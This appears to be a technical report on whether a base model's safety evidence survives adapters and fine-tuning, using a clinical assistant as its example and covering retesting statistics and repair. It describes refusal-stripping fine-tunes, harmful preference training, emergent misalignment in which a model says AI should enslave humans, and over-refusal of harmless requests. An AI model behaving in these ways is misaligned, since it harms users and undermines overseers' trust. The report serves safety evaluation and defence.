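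*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Safety training with LoRA produced weight changes that overlapped very little with the main directions of the model's own weights, with a similarity typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. This is good evidence that a company can add safety training without damaging the model's other skills, but weaker evidence that a clinical adapter added later would leave the safety training intact.

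Keeping the protected activations intact may not be enough either. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning can leave a model's internal representation of danger in place while disrupting the late layers that turn it into a refusal. Li and colleagues had instead traced the problem to the representation, which changed after LoRA training in their tests.

The length of training also matters. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), Springer, Lee and colleagues argue that training can at first avoid the directions that matter for safety and then curve into them. Under their idealised assumptions, the damage initially grows with at least the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time could multiply the damage by sixteen. SaLoRA applies C at every step, which blocks this drift along the protected directions of each layer. But Li and colleagues calculate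 C before training, and other directions may become important for safety as the earlier layers change.

Later designs restrict the adapter differently. *CSULoRA* (2026) shrinks the suspect parts of a finished adapter instead of deleting them, and needs no further training. It finds those parts by comparing the base model with a copy from before its safety training, but a company that licenses the model may not have that copy.

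### What each method can inherit

Facts about the base's origin carry over whichever method the company chooses. For the other evidence, the choice matters a great deal:

| Attachment | What stays the same by construction | Evidence the product can inherit | What someone must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output module on a frozen base | The base's answers and the other modules' outputs, if no module feeds the shared activations | All test results for those answers and outputs | The new module's accuracy and capabilities, shared errors, running time |
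| Outside filter that only blocks | Every answer that gets through is the base's own | Attack success rate and capability limit, as upper limits | Harmless requests and answers that it blocks |
| Instructions, documents or tools | The base's weights | Results from tests with similar text and tools | Refusals and capabilities with the actual text and tools |
| Disentangled Safety Adapter | The base's weights, and its answers to requests labelled safe | Test results for those answers | The classifier's mistakes and the adjusted answers |
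| Adapter kept separate | The base's weights, and its answers when the adapter is off | All results for requests that bypass the adapter; the capability limit, if evaluators tried stronger fine-tuning | All behaviour with the adapter on |
| SaLoRA | One layer's output along the protected directions, for the same input to that layer | As for a separate adapter, if the software can switch it off | All behaviour with the adapter on |
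| Merged adapter | Nothing that fixes the model's answers | The capability limit, on the same condition | All behaviour, using the merged file |
| Full fine-tuning | Nothing that fixes the model's answers | The capability limit, on the same condition | All behaviour |

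## What an add-on can do to the base model's safety behaviour

An adapter can change any answer the base model gives, and it can make the model less safe even when the training data looks harmless. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that Meta's Llama 2 chat model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with more harmful requests after being fine-tuned on ordinary collections of instructions and answers. Li and colleagues got a similar result with LoRA adapters trained on Alpaca, one of those collections. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a few passes over harmless data can erase a model's refusals completely.

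That is the bad end of the range. Studies that compare finished models with their bases find large losses, small ones and some improvements.

### A medical fine-tune under stress

The case closest to the clinical company's comes from Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on medical dialogues and exam questions, then compared the result with the original. They tested whether the model's clinical judgement held up when patients talked as they do in real life, but did not test refusals.

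Clinicians wrote 40 cases for each of six tests, and each case had a clean and a stressed version. In one stressed case, a patient insists that he doesn't drink, although his blood results point to alcohol. An answer counts as flipped if the model gets the clean version right and the stressed version wrong.

| Test | Original Qwen3-8B | After medical fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the most urgent problem, clean text | 38 of 40 correct | 34 of 40 correct |
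| The same cases in a patient's everyday words | 8 of 38 flipped | 10 of 34 flipped |
| Spotting a contradiction, clean text | 33 of 40 correct | 28 of 40 correct |
| The same cases, told by an unreliable patient | 9 of 33 flipped | 14 of 28 flipped |
| Changing only the patient's sex, age or home area | 6 of 40 pairs differed | 13 of 40 pairs differed |

Results were worse after fine-tuning in every row, but the counts are small. Shen and colleagues tested whether stress changed each model's answers, and didn't report a direct test of one model against the other. If fine-tuning had made no difference, there would be about an 11% chance of a gap at least as large as the one between 9 in 33 and 14 in 28, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The gap in the last row is about as uncertain. The pattern across all five rows is more persuasive than any single row,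 but it comes from only one fine-tune.

Shen and colleagues also scored how efficiently each model picked out the clinical facts. After fine-tuning, the score fell from 1.17 to 0.64 on cases padded with irrelevant detail but rose from 0.05 to 0.27 on cases with a distressed patient, which contradicts their claim that the fine-tuned model was worse on everything. The published formula can't give more than 1 for any answer longer than a few words, yet GPT-5 scores almost 5, so the paper may have left out a scaling factor.

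A low flip rate can also be misleading. A compressed Qwen model with 32 billion weights flipped in only 2 of 38 contradiction cases, fewer than GPT-5. But it extracted far fewer clinical facts, so it may have been stable mainly because it took in so little of what the patient said. The clinical company would need to measure both flip rate and fact extraction.

An add-on that preserved the original model's behaviour would still inherit a weakness, because that model abandoned more than a quarter of its correct judgements when a patient contradicted the findings. If the base model's developer had tested only clean cases and refusals, its statement of evidence would have omitted this weakness, and the company would have had no figure to compare its own product with.

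### Medical models in charge of a robot

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, did test harmful requests, and on many more models. Each model directed a simulated robot in a hospital room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medicine. Their main measure was the violation rate, the share of responses that GPT-5.4 judged to breach the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

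Fourteen of the 72 models were medical versions of a general model that was also in the study. Medical training lowered the violation rate in seven of the 14 pairs. Across all the pairs, the rate fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points, a change that chance could easily produce (p = 0.451).

The average change was near zero, but individual medical models moved in both directions. The UltraMedical models, built on Llama 3 and 3.1, were consistently safer than their bases, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its base at 4 billion weights and safer at 27 billion. Knowing that an adapter is medical is therefore little help in predicting whether it will make the base refuse more or less often. The UltraMedical result suggests that a company can add medical skill without losing safety, but Nakao and Takemoto didn't isolate which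 part of UltraMedical's training was responsible.

An improvement can also leave a model a long way from safe. All 17 Llama models in the study had violation rates above 60%.

The robot needs commands in a fixed, machine-readable format, and Nakao and Takemoto point to earlier evidence that models refuse less reliably when they write in such formats than when they chat. If so, a refusal rate measured in conversation wouldn't apply to the robot, even without an adapter. Most model families also resisted orders to steal supplies or smash equipment better than orders to delay an emergency response or adjust a device, which look more like normal hospital work.

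A prompt is an add-on too, and Nakao and Takemoto tried one on the 17 models with violation rates above 80%. It reminded the model to behave responsibly, both before and after the instruction. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%, and the smaller MedGemma model's refusals of harmless instructions rose from 7.0% to 96.3%. A company that tested only harmful requests would have missed those refusals and could have counted the prompt as a success for that model.

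GPT models wrote most of the instructions, checked them and judged the responses, so blind spots common to those models could have affected the results. The two researchers read 45 of the responses and found the scores reasonable.

### Public derivatives of two small models

Companies often download a model that a stranger has fine-tuned. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) collected about 2,700 public derivatives of four small base models and shortlisted some with good documentation. They tested derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B against the official instruction-tuned versions.

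Their safety score is 100 minus the attack success rate, averaged over five test sets. The official Llama model scored 55.8 and the official Qwen model 64.0. A separate score measures willingness to answer harmless requests. This table gives each derivative's change from its official model, in points:

| Model | What the training was for | Safety | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama, ordinary** | | | |
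| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, using a content-safety dataset | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | Writing code | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions step by step | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| **Llama, unsafe on purpose** | | | |
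| Abliterated | Removing refusals | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| **Qwen, ordinary** | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| DynaGuard | Checking text against rules | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Calling software functions | +18.5 | −29.7 |
| **Qwen, unsafe on purpose** | | | |
| hh_harmful | Giving harmful answers | −2.7 | −18.6 |

Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama group. That average includes the deliberately unsafe model and Meta's raw model, which had no instruction tuning and scored 17.5 points lower than the official one. The six ordinary fine-tunes lost 3.3 points on average.

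Even that figure may be too high. Han and Takahashi measured how far each model's weights in one middle layer had moved from the official version. Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct had both moved 18.3%, the same distance as Meta's raw model, while the other ordinary Llama fine-tunes had moved between 0.9% and 3.8%. The makers of those two probably started from the raw model, which had little refusal training to damage. The remaining four lost only 0.6 points on average, with changes from −5.7 to +6.2. This matters to a buyer mainly because a version record that says "based on Llama-3.2-1B" could refer to either of two models with very different safety.

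A model's safety score can rise while its handling of harmless requests gets worse. Qwen3-1.7B-FC gained 18.5 points on harmful requests but lost 29.7 on harmless ones, so it had largely learned to refuse more requests of both kinds. A hospital pharmacist asking about a sedative would be worse off with it.

The two models that people made unsafe on purpose lost less safety than Sushi-Coder, whose maker wanted it to program better. One reason may be that such small models have few refusals to lose. The official Llama model already complied with about 44% of the harmful requests. Another reason may be noise in the scoring. Three language models voted on each answer, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of the 275,966 answers for which Han and Takahashi compared their votes. On three of the five safety test sets, the judges saw the answer but not the request. Some replies that open with an apology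 and a refusal still count as harmful in the results. A change of two or three points therefore means little, but noise is less likely to explain the 13.5-point loss.

Larger derivatives show the same spread. A LoRA adapter for coding lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety score by 13.3 points, and a version built to screen content gained 11.9. Two versions deliberately made unsafe scored slightly higher than the official model. One had lost 31.2 points on general knowledge and reasoning, and its reply to a question about hacking was that it didn't understand, which the judges counted as a refusal. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had warned about such incoherent replies, which seem to have made a damaged model look safe here.

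The models in this study are much weaker than those a hospital would probably buy, and it isn't clear whether larger models keep their safety behaviour better after further training. Among four derivatives of a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, the changes ran from −6.4 to +1.6, a narrower range, but four models are too few to draw a conclusion. Nakao and Takemoto found that larger and newer open models obeyed fewer harmful instructions, but that comparison between models doesn't show how well any of them would withstand further training. Size doesn't protect a model from someone who sets out to remove its refusals, as Wallace and colleagues did almost completely with gpt-oss-120b.

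### Emergent misalignment

A company that trains on clinical text would naturally retest clinical answers and refusals, but fine-tuning can also change behaviour in areas that seem unrelated to the training data, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned. In some, it said AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

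The controls are the most informative part of Betley and colleagues' study. A model trained on secure code behaved normally, so training on code alone wasn't the cause. Another model was trained on the same kind of insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for the code to teach a security class. That model almost never gave misaligned answers, so the apparent intent behind the code mattered as well as the code itself. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to comply with harmful requests. It refused far less often than the insecure-code model, but gave fewer misaligned answers to the open questions.

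That last comparison is a problem for anyone who uses refusals as a measure of safety, because a product could pass the base developer's refusal test and still give malicious advice to a user who asked for nothing harmful.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers have produced the effect in several model families, at different sizes and with different fine-tuning methods, even with a single rank-one adapter. Some used bad medical advice instead of insecure code. The clinical company therefore has an extra reason to check its training examples for errors, because a batch of letters with wrong doses could produce the same effect as well as teach the model wrong doses.

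Researchers still disagree about why this happens, and some are looking for a common mechanism inside the models. Earlier studies found similar directions in the activations of separately fine-tuned models, and pushing the activations along those directions changed the models' behaviour. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, by their link to the misaligned behaviour. Three of the five top-ranked locations recurred in every fine-tuned model. If narrow training mostly activates something the base model already contains, that would help explain how such a small adapter can have such a broad effect.

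Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found further evidence that the base matters. They recorded a model's activations on the test questions before any narrow training, and could predict from them how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. A base developer might use these predictions to give its customers a list of the questions most likely to get misaligned answers, to test first.

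*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces the effect but finds it very sensitive to minor features of the training data. A handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this recovery depended on the length of the responses. When lengths were evened out and the content was kept the same, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A company that tried to repair its assistant with a few well-behaved examples might therefore have changed little more than the assistant's style.

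Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the measured misalignment rate changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with a different judge or threshold. Its own test compares each fine-tuned model with its base and with a matched model trained on harmless data. Suppose the base gives misaligned answers to 2% of questions, the clinical model 6%, and a model trained on equally long but harmless letters 5%. Only one point of the clinical model's four-point increase comes from the content of the clinical letters. The company still has to deal with the whole increase, but it can use the comparison to judge whether cleaning the letters is likely to help.

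### Can a contract protect the safety behaviour?

If safety behaviour occupied a known part of the model, an interface contract could forbid add-ons from changing that part. Much of the research on mechanism is about whether such a part exists.

Springer and colleagues think that it does. They cite an experiment in which removing about 3% of a model's weights, carefully chosen, destroyed its safety, while removing a similar share elsewhere left its abilities intact. Their theory describes the damage from a small weight change Δθ as roughly

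½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

Here F is a matrix that measures how strongly the model's safe answers respond to a change in each direction. Suppose only 1,000 directions matter in a model with 8 billion weights. A change in a random direction would put about one eight-millionth of its squared length into those directions, so inheritance would be almost automatic.

Springer and colleagues attribute the damage to the drift described earlier, in which training curves into the sensitive directions. Their fourth-power law follows because the distance moved along those directions grows with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of that distance.

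An experiment in *RefusalGuard* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples shifted the directions linked to refusal, and harmful requests activated them less and less during training. General forgetting didn't adequately explain these changes. Because the examples were harmful, the result is better evidence about an attacker than about a company fine-tuning on discharge letters.

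On this view, a contract could work much like a satellite's keep-out zone. The base model's developer would publish the protected directions, and the company would show that its adapter hardly changes the model along them. Anyone with both files could check this in minutes. As with SaLoRA, though, directions chosen before training could go out of date.

Ponkshe and colleagues doubt that a model's weights contain directions specific to safety that could be protected. In one experiment they fine-tuned models on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful exchanges. They then kept only the part of each weight change that lay along the main directions of the model's earlier alignment training. Compared with keeping the part along random directions, this made the maths training more effective and the harmful training more harmful. Any change along the alignment directions seems to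 have a large effect, good or bad.

Another experiment compared the weight changes from useful, harmful and safety training. If harmful training undid the effects of safety training, the changes from those two should overlap more than any other pair. They never did, and in some cases they overlapped the least. A contract that barred add-ons from changing the weights in these directions would then limit the clinical skill along with the harm, so the company would lose accuracy in exchange for safety.

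For the public derivatives, Han and Takahashi extracted a single refusal direction from each model. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the small models' weights almost at right angles to this direction, with about as much overlap as expected by chance. Sushi-Coder would have passed a contract requiring its refusal direction to stay close to its base's, since the two had a similarity of 0.97 out of 1, yet its safety score dropped by 13.5 points.

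Han and Takahashi also tried strengthening such directions in the fine-tuned models. The strongest version raised the Qwen group's safety score by 12.2 points, but cut willingness to answer harmless requests by 21.8 points and general ability by 12.8. A gentler version raised the safety score by 3.5 points and cut willingness to answer harmless requests by only 1.9. Safety and usefulness seem to be partly separable, but a keep-out zone needs them to be more separable than this. None of this refutes Springer and colleagues, whose sensitive region may have many more than one direction.

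A contract about training data looks no easier to write, because the company may not be able to prevent the damage by screening out examples that conflict with safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tested this by training on three subsets of harmless data: the examples that conflicted most with safety, those that conflicted least, and a random selection. All three broke safety to a comparable degree.

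Peng and colleagues propose limiting changes to weights and activations together. For a layer with weights W and input h, they approximate the change in output, before the layer's final step, as the sum of WΔh and ΔWh. Protecting only the weights still allows Δh to change the output, and protecting only the activations still allows ΔW to change it for requests that nobody tried during training. The WΔh term is the leak in the earlier two-layer SaLoRA example. The same request can produce new activations only if some earlier weight has changed, so the argument doesn't apply to a fully frozen model. In their experiments on four models, the combined method had the lowest harmfulness scores of those compared. It is a promising way to train an adapter, but the company would still have to test the result.

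A contract could also leave the weights alone and limit how far the answers may change. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, select training examples that improve the target task while keeping "off-target drift" within a budget. The drift D compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to each possible answer, averaged over a chosen set of reference prompts. It is zero if nothing has changed. It also comes with a guarantee: for any kind of bad answer, the average increase in its probability on those prompts is at most

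√(D/2)

This is close to what the clinical company has been looking for. The base model's developer could supply 2,000 harmful requests as the reference prompts, and the company could estimate D without a judge model, so disagreements between judges wouldn't affect the estimate. To guarantee an average increase of no more than one percentage point, D would have to stay below 0.0002.

That is a very small number, because drift adds up over an answer. If the two models differ by only 0.001 per word, a 200-word answer has a drift of 0.2, and the guarantee allows an increase of up to 32 percentage points. The real increase might be nearly zero, but the company couldn't prove it this way. The limit also applies only to the average over the reference prompts, so the model could stay within it and still have changed completely on a handful of requests.

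Jung and colleagues report less drift with competitive results on the target task in four settings, including medical questions. This is slightly at odds with the finding that the choice of harmless examples made no difference, although the two studies selected examples differently and measured different things. Jung and colleagues' method controls an estimate of drift made before training starts, so the company would still have to measure the finished model. It could reduce the amount of judging by first reading the requests on which the two models differ most.

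## Retesting one add-on and repairing it when it fails

No contract on weights, training data or drift can yet guarantee that an adapter leaves the base model's refusals intact, so the clinical company has to test the combination. The extra work could range from a few tests to full qualification, as with a modified satellite part (ECSS's category C).

### A five-step procedure

An AI counterpart of delta qualification could run as follows:

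1. List the claims about the base model that the add-on could disturb.
2. For each claim, write down how much the product may lose and still pass.
3. Run the same tests on the base model and on the product, with the same settings and the same judge.
4. Add tests for the new task.
5. Compare the results with the limits, then accept the product, restrict its use, repair it or reject it.

Because the clinical assistant uses an adapter, every claim about the model's answers goes on the list. An illustrative plan might be:

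| What the company checks | Test | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 1,500 requests in each language the product serves | Refusal rate at most 2 points below the base's |
| Answers harmless requests that sound alarming | 1,500 questions, many from pharmacists | At most 2 points more refusals than the base |
| Gives no malicious advice unprompted | 1,500 open questions unrelated to medicine | At most 1 point more such answers than the base |
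| Stays below the danger threshold in biology | The developer's biology tests, with the product's own tools | Still below the threshold |
| Drafts correct letters (new task) | 500 letters, checked by clinicians | At most one letter with a wrong dose |

The company can judge a limit by its consequences. If 1,000 harmful requests reach the assistant each month, a loss of 2 points means about 20 more harmful answers. The company should set the limit before anyone sees the results, because a team that has just spent two months on the adapter will readily accept a loss of 3 points.

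In the third step, the company should measure the base model's refusal rate itself instead of copying it from the developer's statement, because the company's judge may differ from the developer's. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a useful control by comparing two sets of answers from the same model. Any difference between them comes from chance or a fault in the test set-up.

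The company should calculate the largest loss that the data still leave plausible, and accept the product only if that loss is within the limit. If the plausible losses lie on both sides of the limit, it needs to test more prompts. A finding of "no significant difference" isn't enough to pass, because a test with 50 prompts will rarely find a significant difference between two similar models, and a company could then pass more easily by testing less.

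### How many prompts the company needs

Some failures are so serious that the company hopes to see none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, that chance is 5% when p is just under 0.1%. So if 3,000 trials produce no failures, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For other large samples with no failures, the upper bound is roughly 3/n. If one letter in 500 has a wrong dose, a similar calculation gives an upper bound just under 1%.

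Public test sets are mostly too small for such claims. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives harmful output once in 1,000 requests. This model would pass all 313 StrongREJECT prompts 73% of the time and all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time. The largest set the paper reviews has 2,100 prompts, so even a perfect score on it only puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.14%.

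For refusals, the company has to compare two rates. Suppose the base refuses 95% of harmful requests and the limit is a fall of 2 points. If the company gives each model its own random sample of prompts, the number per model is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p)/δ²

where p is 0.95 and δ is 0.02. This comes to about 1,470. The 1.645 holds the chance of passing a product that has lost the full 2 points to 5%. The 0.842 gives a product that has lost nothing an 80% chance of passing.

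With samples of this size, the uncertainty is about 1.3 points, so the product passes only if its measured refusal rate is within about 0.7 points of the base's. A product that has really lost 1 point, a loss the company has said it can tolerate, would pass only about a third of the time. Raising its chance of passing to 80% would take about 6,400 prompts per model. A company that expects some loss should plan a larger test or account for that loss when choosing its limit.

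### Why the same prompts should go to both models

Pairing, which means sending each prompt to both models, can shrink the test considerably. Some requests are hard for any model to recognise as harmful. With separate samples, one model may happen to get more of them, but with shared prompts that kind of luck cancels out. If the true refusal rates are equal, the formula becomes

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d/δ²

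where d is the share of prompts that one model refuses and the other answers. Two models that each refused 95% of the time at random would disagree on 9.5% of prompts, and the answer would again be about 1,470. An adapter starts as an exact copy of the base, so the real disagreement may be much lower. At 3%, about 460 prompts are enough. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a more general formula, which also allows for several answers to each prompt.

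Random sampling can cancel this advantage, because a model at temperature 1 sometimes gives different answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the noise from sampling answers is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. In its example with 164 questions, pairing alone left a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and also averaging repeated answers reduced it to 1 or 2. The company should therefore ask each question several times.

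Whoever runs the retest must also count only independent trials. If 300 harmful requests are each written ten ways, and the ten versions always succeed or fail together, the 3,000 prompts amount to only 300 independent trials. A perfect score then puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 1% instead of 0.1%. For this reason, *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples whole questions when it estimates uncertainty. It also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) points out that even a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

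### What no sample covers

All these calculations assume that the test prompts come from the same population as the requests the product will receive. Suppose 2% of real requests contain forty pages of notes, the product mishandles half of those requests, and the test includes none of them. The product then fails on 1% of all requests, ten times the 0.1% bound from a perfect score on 3,000 short prompts. Adding more short prompts would tighten that bound but still miss these failures. An attacker who finds the weakness can also send only long documents and succeed half the time.

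Statisticians can estimate the probability that the next input will reveal a new kind of failure. A classical method divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of trials, so six such types in 3,000 trials give an estimate of about 0.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this probability that stays valid no matter when the tester stops. The researchers checked the bound by drawing repeated samples from a fixed set of 4,961 coding sessions, for which they could calculate the true probability. The bound helps a company decide whether to keep sampling, but it too applies only to inputs from the source being sampled.

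The fourth step of the procedure exists partly for this reason. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing safety losses after fine-tuning. In one case, the researchers trained a credit assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on a general test fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but on prompts about fair lending, the share of answers that justified a decision by a protected trait such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

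Seth and colleagues also describe a "collapse" in fair-lending refusals, from 8.3% to zero. The fair-lending percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so the test probably used about 24 prompts, and refusals may have fallen from two to none. Chance could easily explain that drop, but it is less likely to explain the rise in biased answers, which would be from 16 to 23 if there were 24 prompts. The original model was already poor at this task, so the company would have needed an absolute limit here as well as a limit on how much performance could fall.

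### Testing every language and checking the judge

Language is one of the easiest kinds of input to overlook. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, an open model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. They trained three adapters that differed only in their random seeds. They then sent 291 harmful requests to each version in four languages, including Swahili, which was not in the training data. An automatic judge called Qwen3Guard flagged unsafe answers and, separately, labelled refusals:

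| Language | Flagged answers, original model | Change after fine-tuning, in points (95% interval) | Change in refusals, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.9% | +0.9 (−1.8 to +3.8) | −5.3 |
| Korean | 5.2% | +12.7 (+8.9 to +16.7) | −10.3 |
| Chinese | 8.6% | +4.4 (+1.1 to +7.7) | −8.1 |
| Swahili | 6.2% | +0.3 (−2.6 to +3.2) | −9.3 |

A team that checked flagged answers only in English would have detected no change, while the Korean rate more than tripled. The English result would also have failed a 2-point limit, because a rise of 3.8 points is plausible given the data.

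The team also could not have predicted the problem from its training data. When Nikkumbh and colleagues left out all the Korean examples, the Korean rate rose by 13.2 points, about as much as before. Training on 600 English examples alone raised it by 8.0 points. In the full experiment, the rate also rose by 11.7 points in Thai and 8.1 in Vietnamese, neither of which was in the training data. So the company should choose its test languages based on which languages the product's users will use.

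The automatic judge's scores also need checking. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers from one of the three training runs without knowing which model had written them. They found rises in unsafe answers of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with the judge's 14.1. An author who had read some of the answers earlier also found more unsafe ones after fine-tuning, but too few to rule out chance. The damage was probably real, but smaller than the judge's scores suggested.

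The judge's errors didn't cancel out in the comparison between the two models, perhaps because fine-tuning also changed the style of the answers. On harmless prompts, the share of Korean answers that the judge flagged rose from 5.6% to 11.1%. Subtracting that rise leaves an increase of 7.2 points on harmful requests. The subtraction is rough, because the harmless prompts were written to sound dangerous and nobody read the answers to them.

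The readings weren't a large burden, since one reader marked 640 rows in less than two hours. Nikkumbh and colleagues recommend scoring harmless prompts with the same judge and having a native speaker read a blinded sample. A hospital supplier should, it seems, do at least this much.

Before testing, the company must also decide whether to count refusals or unsafe answers. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a check for explicit refusals and a safety judge disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful requests. In 92% of the disagreements, the judge rated the answer safe although it contained no recognisable refusal. Some of these answers might be evasive or incoherent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the two measures can move in opposite directions. As they trained a small Llama model for longer, the measured harmfulness of its answers fell while its measured compliance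 rose.

Differences between test sets can be just as large. One medical model that Seth and colleagues trained refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. They scored AdvBench by checking for phrases that typically open a refusal, so a refusal in unusual words would have counted as compliance. A company that averaged the two results would report about 51%, which is far from both.

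### Screening an adapter by its weights

Testing answers takes time, so a company that downloads adapters might hope to reject bad ones by inspecting their files. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tried this with 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten came from ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. Eight came from preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer in a pair, but Paul reversed the labels so that the model learned to favour the harmful answer. Six more learned in the same way to favour the unhelpful answer. Paul built most of the rest without training, by writing a change in the model's activations directly into the weights.

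For each layer, Paul used singular value decomposition to split the matrix BA into its main directions. He recorded how strong the directions were (the "spectrum" of the title) and how closely they lined up with those of the ordinary adapters. A simple classifier then gave each adapter a drift score and separated ordinary adapters from the rest without error. Across the 24 ordinary and preference-trained adapters, the drift score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the attack success rate on 330 harmful requests, where 1 would mean that both ranked the adapters in the same order.

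That is a promising result for a test that never runs the model, but most of the correlation comes from the gap between two clusters. Ordinary adapters scored near 0.001 and preference-trained ones near 0.999. The second cluster included adapters that had learned to be unhelpful, whose average attack success rate was 15.3%, not far above the ordinary adapters' 11.2%. Adapters that had learned to favour harm averaged 26.6%. A high score therefore showed that the training had been unusual, but the model had only sometimes become dangerous.

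The screen, a classifier trained on preference-trained adapters, failed completely on directly written ones. It rated all of them healthier than every preference-trained adapter, even though they were so badly broken that the model produced gibberish. One automatic judge labeled 99.4% of the gibberish unsafe, while GPT-4o found nothing harmful in 300 samples. The screen might do less badly on a working adapter made by a new method, but Paul had none to test.

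The clinical company has a more basic reason for caution: it worries about refusals lost through ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, and Paul's experiment counted ordinarily fine-tuned adapters as healthy. The study also covers only one small model, and the groups held back for testing had only two to five adapters each. A company with hundreds of downloaded adapters could use such a screen to decide which to test first, but it should still retest all of them, including those with low scores.

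### A clinical assistant from fine-tuning to repair

Seth and colleagues followed a product much like the clinical company's through the whole process. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 patient-doctor consultations. The model took on a helpful medical manner, and its score on MedMCQA, which consists of multiple-choice medical exam questions, stayed close to the original's. But its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions such as how to make illegal drugs.

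Since they had the original model, they could try to repair the new one by arithmetic on its weights. They gave a copy of the original extra safety training and subtracted the original's weights from the result. The difference, S, is a change that should make a model safer. The simplest repair, called task arithmetic, adds a fraction of it to every layer they want to correct:

W_repaired = W_tuned + αS

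The choice of α turned out to matter a great deal. In a separate trial at full strength, the refusal rate fell to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%, which is worse than guessing among four options. They then tuned three methods separately:

| Version | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | MedMCQA score | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | |
| After medical fine-tuning | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | |
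| Task arithmetic, α = 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 seconds |
| RESTA, α = 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 seconds |
| SafeMerge | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 seconds |

SafeMerge did best. It compares each layer with the safety change and blends in safer weights only where the layer has moved away from that change. When the researchers asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a cabinet without leaving a record, the fine-tuned model repeated a stock sentence about regulations, while the repaired model refused plainly. The repaired model didn't do this well on every one of the eighteen trial questions.

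This repaired model would still fail under the clinical company's plan. It recovered about half of the lost HarmBench refusals but was still 15 points below the original, and the plan's limit is 2. One test set isn't enough. RESTA, for example, raised refusals slightly on HarmBench but lowered them on AdvBench.

The results also leave out how often the model refuses harmless requests, which the company would need to know. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied SafeMerge to five other fine-tuned models, and refusals of harmless requests rose by 11 to 19 points. Seth and colleagues used different settings, which may have been gentler.

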